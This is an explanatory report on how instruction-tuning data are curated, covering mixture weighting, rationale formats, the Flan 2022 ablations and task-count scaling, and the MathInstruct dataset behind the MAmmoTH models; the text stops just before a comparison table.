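# Data curation for instruction tuning: how subject coverage and rationale format shape what a model learns

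## What instruction-tuning data contain and how they are mixed

In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned to continue text and train it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers new requests in the same way. Most collections of these pairs combine many datasets, such as school mathematics, programming exercises, everyday questions, and requests the model should refuse. Data curation is the work of choosing and preparing these datasets. Curators decide which subjects and tasks to include, how much of each to use, and how much of the reasoning each response spells out. These decisions affect how well the trained model handles both familiar problems and kinds of problems that weren't in the collection.

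### From pretraining to instruction tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The resulting model completes text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic mismatch between next-token prediction on raw text and the goal of following instructions.

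Instruction tuning narrows that gap with far less data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the Allen Institute for AI's open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned the smaller reasoning model on about 2.27 million examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training (SFT and reinforcement learning included) at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. For SmolLM3, another small open model, the figures are 37.5 billion tokens for post-training and 8 trillion for pretraining.

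Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss. The usual loss for instruction tuning is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $n$ for the number of examples. $P_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $R_i$ its response, $|R_i|$ the response's length in tokens, and $r_{i,j}$ the response's $j$-th token. $N$ is the number of response tokens in the whole collection. $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the response. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01. Pretraining uses the same kind of sum over every token of a document. Instruction tuning leaves out the prompt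 tokens, so the model is trained only to predict responses.

Leaving the prompt out of the loss is conventional but may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, testing 35 weightings of prompt and response tokens on each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The conventional weighting never gave the best average score, and the best weighting beat it by a relative 6.55% or so. They chose the best weighting using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the gain. Comparing two data mixtures is still fair if both runs use the same loss.

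Now suppose the examples come from $K$ sources, a source being one dataset or one type of task. Sorting the sum by source gives the loss of the mixture:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,L_k(\theta),\qquad w_k=\frac{N_k}{N},\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

$L_k$ is the average loss on source $k$, $N_k$ the number of its response tokens, and $w_k$ its share. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) also defines shares by tokens. Pretraining researchers use the same construction. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), $w_k$ is the probability that the next training sequence comes from source $k$.

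Every term in the sum depends on the same $\theta$. A training step that lowers the loss on mathematics therefore also changes the parameters used for code and conversation, and may make the model better or worse at them. When training on one source changes performance on another task, the effect is called transfer, or negative transfer if performance falls.

A category's share of the tokens can differ greatly from its share of the examples. In a mixture of 1,000 chat examples with 200-token responses and 1,000 mathematics examples with 3,800-token responses, chat makes up half the examples but only 5% of the response tokens (200,000 of 4,000,000). Averaging the loss within each example and then across examples would restore the even split. Training software can determine this weighting without anyone noticing. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier open mixture from the Allen Institute,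 traces a performance gap to a widely used training library that weighted examples equally, instead of tokens, when it processed a batch in pieces. The researchers switched to a summed loss, which weights all tokens equally and generally gave better results on their early mixtures.

### One problem, four responses

Many training responses contain a rationale, the part that shows how to reach the answer. One such problem could be: "A bakery makes 60 rolls in the morning and a third as many in the afternoon. How many bags of 8 can it fill?"

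A bare answer is the shortest possible response:

> 10

The loss covers one or two tokens. The example trains the model to answer "10" directly, without writing down any partial results, and doesn't show it how to reach that answer.

A chain of thought (CoT) sets out steps in ordinary language:

> In the afternoon the bakery makes 60 / 3 = 20 rolls. Together that is 60 + 20 = 80 rolls. 80 / 8 = 10, so it fills 10 bags.

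The model now imitates a sequence of small predictions, each of which can use the earlier results. It still has to do every calculation itself, and an error in one step makes the later steps wrong.

A program of thought (PoT) turns the same steps into code:

```python
morning = 60
afternoon = morning // 3
print((morning + afternoon) // 8)
```

A rationale written as a program trains the model to translate a situation into variables and operations, and a Python interpreter then does the arithmetic. *MAmmoTH* (Yue, Qu and colleagues, 2023) combined word and program rationales in one mathematics dataset, MathInstruct, partly because programs calculate precisely but are poorly suited to abstract subjects such as formal logic.

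A long reasoning trace keeps the attempts that failed:

> A third of 60 is 20, and 20 / 8 = 2.5 bags. Half a bag makes no sense. Wait, that counts only the afternoon. The total is 60 + 20 = 80, and 80 / 8 = 10. To check, 10 bags of 8 make 80 rolls, and subtracting the morning's 60 leaves 20, which is a third of 60. The answer is 10.

Here the model imitates trying something, noticing that the result is odd, going back, and checking at the end. The loss treats the mistaken "2.5 bags" exactly as it treats the correct lines, so training makes the mistake more likely as well as the recovery. Datasets of this kind usually store a question, the "thinking" tokens and a final answer. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes this format for recent reasoning models. Real traces are much longer than this one (Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens when generating theirs),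 so a curator who changes the rationale format of a source also changes its weight in the loss.

### Assembling a mixture

Building an instruction-tuning dataset starts with collecting sources. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's researchers surveyed public datasets and included real conversations between users and chatbots, requests written by volunteers, and older language-processing tasks. They rejected one popular set of shared chatbot conversations because its legal status was doubtful. To fill gaps, they had GPT-4o write new requests. They gave it about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people to vary the requests, because a model otherwise tends to repeat itself.

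Curators convert data from different sources to a single format. Yue and colleagues rewrote all 13 parts of MathInstruct as instructions with responses. Conversations also need markers that show where each speaker begins. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes the standard method, in which the model receives the whole conversation as one sequence and a mask limits the loss to the assistant's tokens. A conversation with five replies therefore trains the model on all five, each predicted from the turns before it.

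Many sources have answers with brief rationales or none. In those cases, a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the responses used to train another model, called the student. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for four existing mathematics datasets. Ettinger and colleagues took long traces from the open reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 and regenerated the incomplete ones.

Teacher models make mistakes, and how well a curator can catch them depends on the subject. Yue and colleagues ran each program GPT-4 wrote and kept those whose output matched the human-annotated answer. Ettinger and colleagues ran generated code against test cases and used small verification programs to check responses to precise instructions. Open-ended advice has no reference answer to check against, and even where one exists, a correct final answer doesn't prove the reasoning is sound, since two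 errors can cancel out. About 50,000 of MathInstruct's 260,000 examples come from a GPT-4 dataset that Yue and colleagues mark as unvalidated.

Next the curator removes duplicates and, more importantly, test questions, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well by recall. The Tülu 3 procedure flags a test question when eight-token runs shared with a single training example cover more than half of the question's tokens. This removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset. The method catches problems that differ only in their numbers but can miss a thorough paraphrase. The researchers also tried comparing texts by meaning, but could not reliably tell a reworded test question from one on a similar subject. Curators sometimes repeat questions deliberately; Ettinger and colleagues kept up to 16 different solutions to the same question.

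Finally, curators decide what share of the mixture each source should supply. The pool of requests for Tülu 3 held 23.3 million items, and a single mathematics dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, supplied 22 million of them, or 94%. The researchers cut it to 50,000, about 5% of the final 939,344. They also repeated 24 handwritten requests ten times each to increase their share. Curators mostly set these shares by trial and judgement, though Li and colleagues have a method that computes them from small training runs.

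The order varies between projects. Guha and colleagues, for instance, settled on sources first and compared teachers last.

### What "coverage" can mean

Curators often describe a mixture as broad or diverse, which can refer to at least five different properties. A mixture can cover many subjects, such as algebra, chemistry and law. It can cover many task types, such as solving, summarising, translating and editing. It can word the same task in many ways, which developers of early collections achieved with templates that phrase the same data point as different instructions. It can range from easy to hard. It can also require different forms of answer, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter, a program or an essay.

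These properties vary independently. A dataset of ten thousand sums, each phrased differently, varies in wording but in little else. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used a language model to label two large open mixtures, Tülu 3's and SmolTalk. Mathematics made up 36% of the Tülu 3 data and 23% of SmolTalk. The mixtures differed far more in the number of turns per conversation. In the Tülu 3 data, 95% of examples consisted of one request and one reply, while 70% of SmolTalk's had several turns. Ranking the two by "diversity" would depend on which property was measured.

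*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) cautions that research groups define "task" differently, so 1,800 tasks in one collection may not be comparable with 1,600 in another.

The same ambiguity affects test results. Researchers call a test in-domain if the training mixture contains problems of its kind and out-of-domain if it does not. Yue and colleagues classify tests by dataset, so they count the mathematics questions in a general knowledge exam as out-of-domain because MathInstruct includes nothing from that exam, even though it contains a lot of algebra. Doing well on those questions shows that a model can handle a new exam, which is a weaker result than handling a new subject.

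### Variety and size

A curator with a mixture of mathematics, code and chat data may want to know whether science data would help. The two obvious experiments for testing this are both flawed.

| Mixture | Maths | Code | Chat | Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Science added, fixed budget | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Science added, no fixed budget | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
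| Control without science | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 48,000 |

A budget is the fixed number of examples, tokens or training steps allowed for each mixture in a comparison. Under a budget of 36,000 examples, adding science displaces a quarter of the other data, including 3,000 mathematics examples. If the mathematics score then falls, the cause may be interference from science or the loss of those examples. Without a fixed budget, adding science displaces nothing, but the model trains on a third more data, so any improvement could come from variety or from size. Only a comparison with the control in the last row, which is equally large but contains no science, can separate these two effects.

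Size alone matters at this scale. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compares sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and finds that models trained on the larger sets generally do better. Size is also a confound in the experiments Ettinger and colleagues used to choose Olmo 3's reasoning mixture. They started from 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. All five additions they list raised the average over nine benchmarks, from 39.2 to between 40.9 and 47.3. Two other runs swapped the code data for a different code dataset instead of adding anything, and both lowered the average. Ettinger and colleagues list no run with another 100,000 examples of the original kind, so the averages cannot separate the effect of variety from that of size. On the individual instruction-following score, however, data on precise instructions produced a rise from 35.7 to 70.4, while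 multilingual data raised it only to 39.6, so extra volume is unlikely to explain the larger gain.

Guha and colleagues hold nearly all their comparisons at 31,600 examples. This removes differences in dataset size but introduces a smaller difference in how often questions repeat, because they reuse questions from any source too small to fill the budget. How much this repetition hurts performance is unresolved. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a test that sampled 64,000 solutions in every condition, before removing wrong ones. Sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 problems gave almost the same average score as sampling 4 to each of 16,000. For long reasoning traces, the number of distinct problems may therefore matter less than one would expect. The result does not settle whether subject coverage matters, since 500 problems can span as many topics as 16,000.

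### How researchers measure the result

The experiments rely on a small set of benchmarks.

- GSM8K consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The standard solutions take two to eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH500 is a random selection of 500 of its test problems, first used in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).
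- AIME is a harder American high-school competition; *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) counts 90 problems over three years.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it.
- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 tasks on which, Longpre and colleagues note, Google's PaLM model did worse than human raters.
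- GPQA contains multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, chemistry and physics, hard for outsiders even with internet access; GPQA Diamond is a higher-quality subset.
- LiveCodeBench tests programming and keeps adding new problems, so that models cannot have seen them all in training, as *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains.
- IFEval tests 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs.

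Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same model repeats the same test. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.2 on MMLU, so a one-point gain on GPQA from a new mixture could easily be chance.

The evidence comes mostly from small, open models, because the leading laboratories do not publish their full mixtures. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 40 points out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Djuhera and colleagues add that even open projects often leave out the ablations behind their data shares, which are experiments that remove or change one ingredient and retrain the model. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find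 a good recipe, but they used a model with 7 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the largest systems. Li and colleagues doubt that shares tuned on a small model remain right for a large one. Even on a single model with 3 billion parameters, their estimate of the best shares shifted as the data budget grew.

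## The Flan 2022 collection: many tasks and some worked reasoning

Before instruction tuning, researchers had built hundreds of labelled datasets for separate language tasks, such as translating a sentence or deciding whether a film review is positive. From 2021, several groups rewrote these datasets as instructions and tested whether a model trained on many tasks could also do tasks it had not been trained on. Google's Flan 2022 combined most of these groups' collections into one with 1,836 tasks. Longpre and colleagues then removed parts of it one at a time and retrained the same small model each time, an early test of what each part contributes.

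### From labelled datasets to instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues built FLAN 2021 from 62 datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and withheld whole clusters for testing. To test natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained on no inference data and also left out paraphrase data because it was so similar. Given only an instruction, their 137-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

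They also withheld three clusters and added the other seven to the training data one by one. The average score on the withheld clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which added almost nothing. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suspected that learning about 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity.

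T0 soon weakened that worry. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 by fine-tuning Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 on existing datasets, using varied prompts written by 36 contributors. They withheld four types of task from training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of the 11 withheld datasets.

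Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) greatly increased the number of tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collecting 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition and sample answers. They varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Scores on unseen tasks kept rising up to 757 training tasks, the most they tried, but stopped improving at about 64 examples per task. A smaller T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0 for word overlap with the reference answers, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

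### Four ingredients

Flan 2022 combines FLAN 2021, Super-Natural Instructions and the prompt pool behind T0, and adds data for dialogue, programming and reasoning. It contains about 15 million examples. Longpre and colleagues count 1,556 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, about 85% of the total. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) reports that only nine datasets came with written rationales. The other 1,827 tasks train the model to give the answer directly.

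The first ingredient is a mixture of prompt settings. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the problem. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the problem (two, three or five in Flan 2022). A chain-of-thought prompt asks for the reasoning, which the training response includes. The bakery problem could appear alone, after three solved word problems, or with a request to reason step by step. Earlier developers had mostly trained for one setting. The Flan templates also vary the position of the instruction, the separators between examples and the way answer options appear.

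The number of tasks also matters, and it can be increased with little extra work by input inversion, which swaps what the model receives with what it must produce. For example, the model may be given a program and write the coding question it solves, or be given one turn of a conversation and write the turns before it. A chain-of-thought example has a question, an explanation and an answer, so it can be inverted in several ways. The model could receive the answer "10" and the explanation, and have to write the question about the bakery. FLAN 2021, T0's prompts and Super-Natural Instructions already contained some inverted tasks. Longpre and colleagues added them for the remaining data, at a rate of three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

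The last ingredient is balancing, which sets each source's share of the training examples. Longpre and colleagues gave all sources equal weight, left each out in turn, and ranked them by the effect on MMLU. They set the final shares partly from this ranking and partly by intuition. FLAN 2021, with the new dialogue and programming data, got 46%, the rest of T0's pool got 28%, and Super-Natural Instructions got 25%, although it supplied most of the tasks. That leaves roughly 1% for the chain-of-thought data.

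### Removing one ingredient at a time

For the ablations, Longpre and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the full mixture and on four versions that each lacked one ingredient. They tested the models on eight tasks from the training mixture, five reasoning datasets, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). On BBH, they asked for the answer alone in one test and for reasoning before the answer in another. In each cell, the first score is zero-shot and the second is few-shot.

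| Training mixture | Trained tasks | Reasoning datasets | MMLU | BBH, answer only | BBH, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
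| No balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| No few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 18.6 / 23.3 |

Removing the chain-of-thought data cut the BBH score with reasoning from 33.9 to 18.2 zero-shot and from 35.2 to 12.0 few-shot, a large effect for nine datasets in a collection of more than 1,800 tasks. The same change lowered scores on the trained tasks by less than two points.

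The 12.0 understates what the model could do. It scored 30.0 on BBH when it gave only the answer, so asking it to reason first lowered its score by 18 points. The rationale data therefore seem to have taught the model, among other things, how to write out steps and still arrive at a usable answer. Even the format is hard for small models. Kim and colleagues noticed that Flan-T5, which was trained on the full mixture, often wrote no rationale when asked for one, so they had to force it to produce at least eight tokens of reasoning.

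The table also doesn't support the idea that rationales alone produced the BBH reasoning score. Every removal lowered it to between 12 and 23.3, and in the zero-shot test, removing inversion or balancing lowered it more than removing the chain-of-thought data did. Inversion and rationales overlap, since some of the inverted tasks came from chain-of-thought examples. But the experiment doesn't explain why the mixture without few-shot prompts dropped to 18.6 in a test that contains no examples.

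The five reasoning datasets are a weaker test of generalisation than BBH, which Flan 2022 does not include. They include GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several inferences, and both are among the nine datasets with rationales in the training mixture, so the fall from 35.8 to 28.8 is partly an in-domain result.

Without balancing, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 45.4 zero-shot and from 52.4 to 45.8 few-shot. The difference was only 0.8 points in the equal-weight experiment, where the T5 scored 47.3 with equal weights and 48.1 with the chosen ones. The two comparisons may not use the same unbalanced mixture, but a gain of five to seven points is hard to rely on when a second experiment showed less than one. Longpre and colleagues also used MMLU to choose the weights, so it is not a fully independent test of them.

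Leaving out whole sources had modest effects in that experiment too. MMLU fell from 47.3 to 44.7 without the T0 data and to 45.7 without FLAN 2021. Removing Super-Natural Instructions, with its 1,556 tasks, lowered the score by half a point, as did removing the nine chain-of-thought datasets. Removing the dialogue data had the smallest effect, at 0.2 points. Without repeated training runs, it's impossible to say which of the smaller differences are real.

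### A few examples in another format

Longpre and colleagues varied the share of few-shot prompts from none to all and found that training on a mix of few-shot and zero-shot prompts improved performance in both settings. One might have expected few-shot training to hurt zero-shot performance, especially in a small model. Instead, including as little as 5% few-shot prompts markedly raised the zero-shot score. When most prompts were few-shot, adding 10% or more zero-shot prompts raised the few-shot score. Both scores peaked somewhere between 10% and 90% few-shot data, so the best share is uncertain.

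The ablation results support this for MMLU, where removing few-shot prompts lowered the zero-shot score by 3 points and the few-shot score by 13.7. But removing these prompts raised the zero-shot score on the five reasoning datasets from 35.8 to 38.9, and raised it slightly on BBH without reasoning. In the first version of the paper, Longpre and colleagues wrote that mixed training gives stronger performance in all settings. In the version for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, they changed this to "equivalent or stronger", which fits the table better.

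A larger experiment had less favourable results. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) added solved examples to the training prompts of a 30-billion-parameter model, in about 7% of prompts in some runs and about a third in others. The average score with five examples in the test prompt fell from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0, and zero-shot averages fell in three of four runs. The trained models often did not answer in the required form. Iyer and colleagues traced part of the problem to the separator, because they had always put the same three line breaks between examples and the model seemed to depend on them. Changing the separator at test time greatly reduced the damage. The Flan templates vary their separators, which may be why mixing prompts with and without examples worked better there, though nobody tested this directly.

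### From 8 tasks to all of them

To measure the effect of the number of tasks, Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and then on all the tasks. Every selection included the tasks they used to test performance on trained tasks. They used MMLU to test performance on unseen tasks.

The MMLU score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks:

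$$S(T)\approx a+b\log_2 T$$

$S$ is the score, $T$ is the number of tasks, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model size. Each doubling of $T$ adds $b$ to the score, so going from 8 tasks to 16 raises it as much as going from 918 to 1,836. Only the smallest T5 model reached its best MMLU score with less than the full collection.

Scores on trained tasks, by contrast, peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the decline came later and was less steep in larger models. Interference from unrelated tasks could cause this, but so could dilution. If a mixture samples all tasks equally, eight tasks make up 4% of a collection of 200 but less than half a percent of one of 1,800. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 16 to 1,024, however, their 30-billion-parameter model's scores stayed level on trained tasks and rose on unseen ones.

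MMLU is also a less strict test of unseen tasks than the one Wei and colleagues used. Longpre and colleagues removed MMLU's questions from the training data but kept other school science exams, several of them multiple choice. A model can therefore score higher on MMLU by getting better at exam questions, without learning a new kind of task.

### Does the number of tasks explain the gain?

The scaling curve counts all tasks equally, an assumption that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison of older collections shows how misleading this can be. They trained the same T5 model on each collection and tested it on MMLU without examples. The model scored 35.6 with Super-Natural Instructions, which has about 1,600 tasks, 41.4 with FLAN 2021, which has 62 datasets, and 46.1 with T0's prompt pool. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a model may stop benefiting from more tasks from one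 source, and name Super-Natural Instructions as an example. Since that collection supplied most of the 1,836 Flan tasks, adding tasks at random mostly adds more from that source.

About 94% of the tasks in *OPT-IML* also occur in Flan 2022. Its largest model had 175 billion parameters, 58 times as many as the T5, but scored lower on MMLU, at 49.1 zero-shot and 47.1 few-shot. Nearly the same list of tasks can therefore lead to quite different results, though the comparison can't identify the cause because the two models also differ in pretraining, architecture, prompts and source shares.

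Training on a single well-chosen task can even generalize better than training on a broad mixture. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (2023) compares the 3-billion-parameter T0 with models trained on one task each. The best of these beat T0 by an average of 3.2 points across 11 unseen datasets. Picking the best of many models after seeing their scores inflates this margin, but the finding still holds.

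Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan (2024), in *SMART*, tested the number of tasks under a fixed budget, using the Flan 2022 data and models with 7 billion parameters. Their method represents each task by the average of its prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then selects tasks one at a time, each time taking the one that adds most to a score for the whole selection. One of the scores they tried is

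$$f(X)=\sum_{i}\max_{j\in X}s_{ij}$$

where $X$ is the set of selected tasks and $s_{ij}$ the similarity between tasks $i$ and $j$. The score is high when every task in the collection has a close relative in the selection. A twentieth inference dataset adds little once the selection contains a similar one. The method gives tasks that add more to the score a larger share of the examples.

With 100,000 examples, the resulting mixture scored 49.1 on MMLU, compared with 45.6 for a mixture with the same number of examples from every task and 44.3 for one sampled in proportion to dataset size. On BBH, its advantage was only about one point, and the proportional mixture scored higher with 25,000 examples. Renduchintala and colleagues also found that, on a limited budget, training on a few representative tasks worked better than training on the whole collection. As they added tasks, performance peaked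 early and then slipped.

This conflicts less with the rising curves from Longpre and colleagues than it seems to. Spreading 25,000 examples over 1,840 tasks leaves about 14 for each, well below the 64 at which Wang and colleagues saw scores level off. Each new task therefore takes examples from others that may still benefit from them. The order in which tasks are added also matters, because a random selection can contain many near-duplicates, while SMART starts with a few tasks that represent many of the others.

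The evidence still supports training on several kinds of task, but the number of tasks is a poor measure of the benefit. A random-selection experiment can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the average effect of the sources they come from. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) avoids much of this problem by counting instructions in artificial string-rewriting tasks.

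### Later tests of the rationale data

Later work supports the chain-of-thought result better than the task count. Iyer and colleagues collected 14 datasets with rationales, including Flan's nine, withheld some for testing, and added the rest to the training mixture of their 30-billion-parameter model. The model's score on two of the withheld datasets rose from 12.2 to 31.6, and several other kinds of unseen task improved too. The overall result was best when rationale data made up 1% of the mixture; at 2% and 4%, the gains on MMLU and some other tests began to shrink. Dialogue data again contributed little. Adding 0.5% lowered the zero-shot average from 46.0 to 44.8, mostly because the model no longer followed the required answer formats.

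Kim and colleagues asked whether nine datasets with rationales were too few. They had OpenAI's Codex model write 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 Flan tasks, giving it the correct answers so that it only had to explain them. Further training on these rationales raised the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5's BBH score with reasoning from 34.1 to 38.4, but lowered its score without reasoning from 37.1 to 36.2. Both scores rose in the 11-billion-parameter version, so the smaller model's slight loss may reflect limited capacity. The extra training itself could explain some of the gain with reasoning, but Kim and colleagues also trained the original 3-billion-parameter T5 on the new rationales alone. It scored 38.0 with reasoning, compared with Flan-T5's original 34.1, after training on about an eighth as many examples.

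These results also revise the early finding that instruction tuning harms small models. Before instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored about 27 on BBH, with or without reasoning. Flan-T5 scored well above that in both tests. The limit that Wei and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters was therefore not general, as they had used a different model family and far fewer tasks.

It is harder to judge how much of this applies to current models. T5 was small and weak by today's standards, and several of the largest effects in these experiments involved answer formats, which a stronger model may need less help with. The training data are also dated. Wang and colleagues note that their tasks lean towards short responses. Kim and colleagues dropped tasks with long outputs because the answer and rationale together had to fit into 512 tokens, whereas a long reasoning trace can be 60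 times that length.

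## MathInstruct: solutions in words and in programs

The rationales in Flan 2022 explain each answer in ordinary language. MathInstruct, the 2023 mathematics dataset, mixes solutions in words with solutions written as programs. Yue and colleagues used it to fine-tune Meta's open Llama-2 and Code Llama models and called the resulting models MAmmoTH. Training on both forms gave the best average over nine tests, but most of the lead over training on programs alone came from multiple-choice questions.

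### What MathInstruct contains

MathInstruct has 13 subsets. Seven reuse solutions from older datasets. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in the other six, marked here with an asterisk.

| Source of the questions | Solutions in words | Solutions as programs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35,000 (two subsets) | 14,000* |
| AQuA-RAT | 90,000 | 9,700* |
| MATH | 7,000 | 7,000* |
| Camel-Math | 50,000 | 0 |
| MathQA | 0 | 25,000 |
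| NumGLUE | 0 | 13,000 |
| College-Math | 1,800* | 0 |
| TheoremQA | 600* | 700* |
| Total (rounded sizes) | 184,400 | 69,400 |

AQuA-RAT supplies almost 40% of MathInstruct's examples. Its multiple-choice algebra questions resemble those in American admission tests for graduate and business schools, and MathQA draws on the same questions. NumGLUE is a mix of arithmetic tasks. TheoremQA has university-level questions that require a theorem to solve.

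Older datasets contained few programs, so Yue and colleagues used GPT-4 mostly to write them. They kept a program only if its output matched the known answer. This check also removed every question for which GPT-4 failed to write a working program, so questions that suit programs are overrepresented in the program half of the dataset.

College-Math did not go through this check. To add more abstract algebra and formal logic, the researchers gave GPT-4 a few examples from the web and had it write both the questions and the solutions. They expect solutions in words to matter most in these subjects, yet College-Math makes up less than 1% of the dataset.

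### One problem for words, one for programs

Suppose the task is to translate "Some CEO is wealthier than everyone" into formal logic. Let $Cx$ stand for "x is a CEO", $Py$ for "y is a person" and $Wxy$ for "x is wealthier than y". A worded solution works through the meaning piece by piece. There is some x who is a CEO. For any y, if y is a person, then x is wealthier than y. The "if" becomes an arrow:

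$$\exists x\,[\,Cx \land \forall y\,(Py \rightarrow Wxy)\,]$$

Replacing the arrow with "and" would make the formula imply that everything is a person. A Python program is little help here because there is nothing to calculate.

Now suppose that n lies between 36 and 72, and the task is to find the range of

$$x=\frac{n^2+2\sqrt{n}\,(n+4)+16}{n+4\sqrt{n}+4}$$

Simplifying this by hand takes careful algebra. A program can simply evaluate it at both ends:

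```python
from math import sqrt
def x(n):
    return (n**2 + 2*sqrt(n)*(n + 4) + 16) / (n + 4*sqrt(n) + 4)
print(x(36), x(72))
```

The output is 28.0 and about 59.03. Since x rises steadily in between, the right option is the range from 28 to 60.

Both problems come from a figure that Yue and colleagues use to show questions where worded solutions work well and programs work badly. The worded answers in the figure are wrong for both. In the logic problem, the model explained the sentence correctly but picked the formula with "and" instead of the arrow. In the range problem, it simplified the fraction incorrectly, miscalculated both ends of the range and chose "None of these". The figure's only correct answer is to a third question, about the sides of a triangle. It still seems plausible that words suit abstract questions and programs suit calculation, but this figure is poor evidence for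 it.

### Programs first, words if they crash

A MAmmoTH model answers in words unless the request ends with a set phrase that asks for a program. For their main results, Yue and colleagues first asked for a program and used its output as the answer. If the program failed to run, they asked the same model for a solution in words. They call this hybrid decoding. On multiple-choice questions, a program may print a number instead of a letter. When an answer named no option, they showed the model the options again and asked for the closest one.

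The rule catches only programs that fail to run. If a program runs but prints a wrong number, that number still counts as the answer, even if the solution in words would have been right.

*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a later method that trains a model to choose between solutions written in words and solutions that use tools. The method selects which kind of solution to use for fine-tuning according to each base model's strengths. The resulting models did as well as or better than the alternatives, and needed less computation than models that always use tools.

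### Where the combined model's lead comes from

Yue and colleagues compared the formats by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the worded solutions, on the programs, and on both. Six of their nine tests require open answers and three are multiple-choice, so the table gives a separate average for each type. It also includes WizardMath, a Llama-2 model trained on data based only on GSM8K and MATH.

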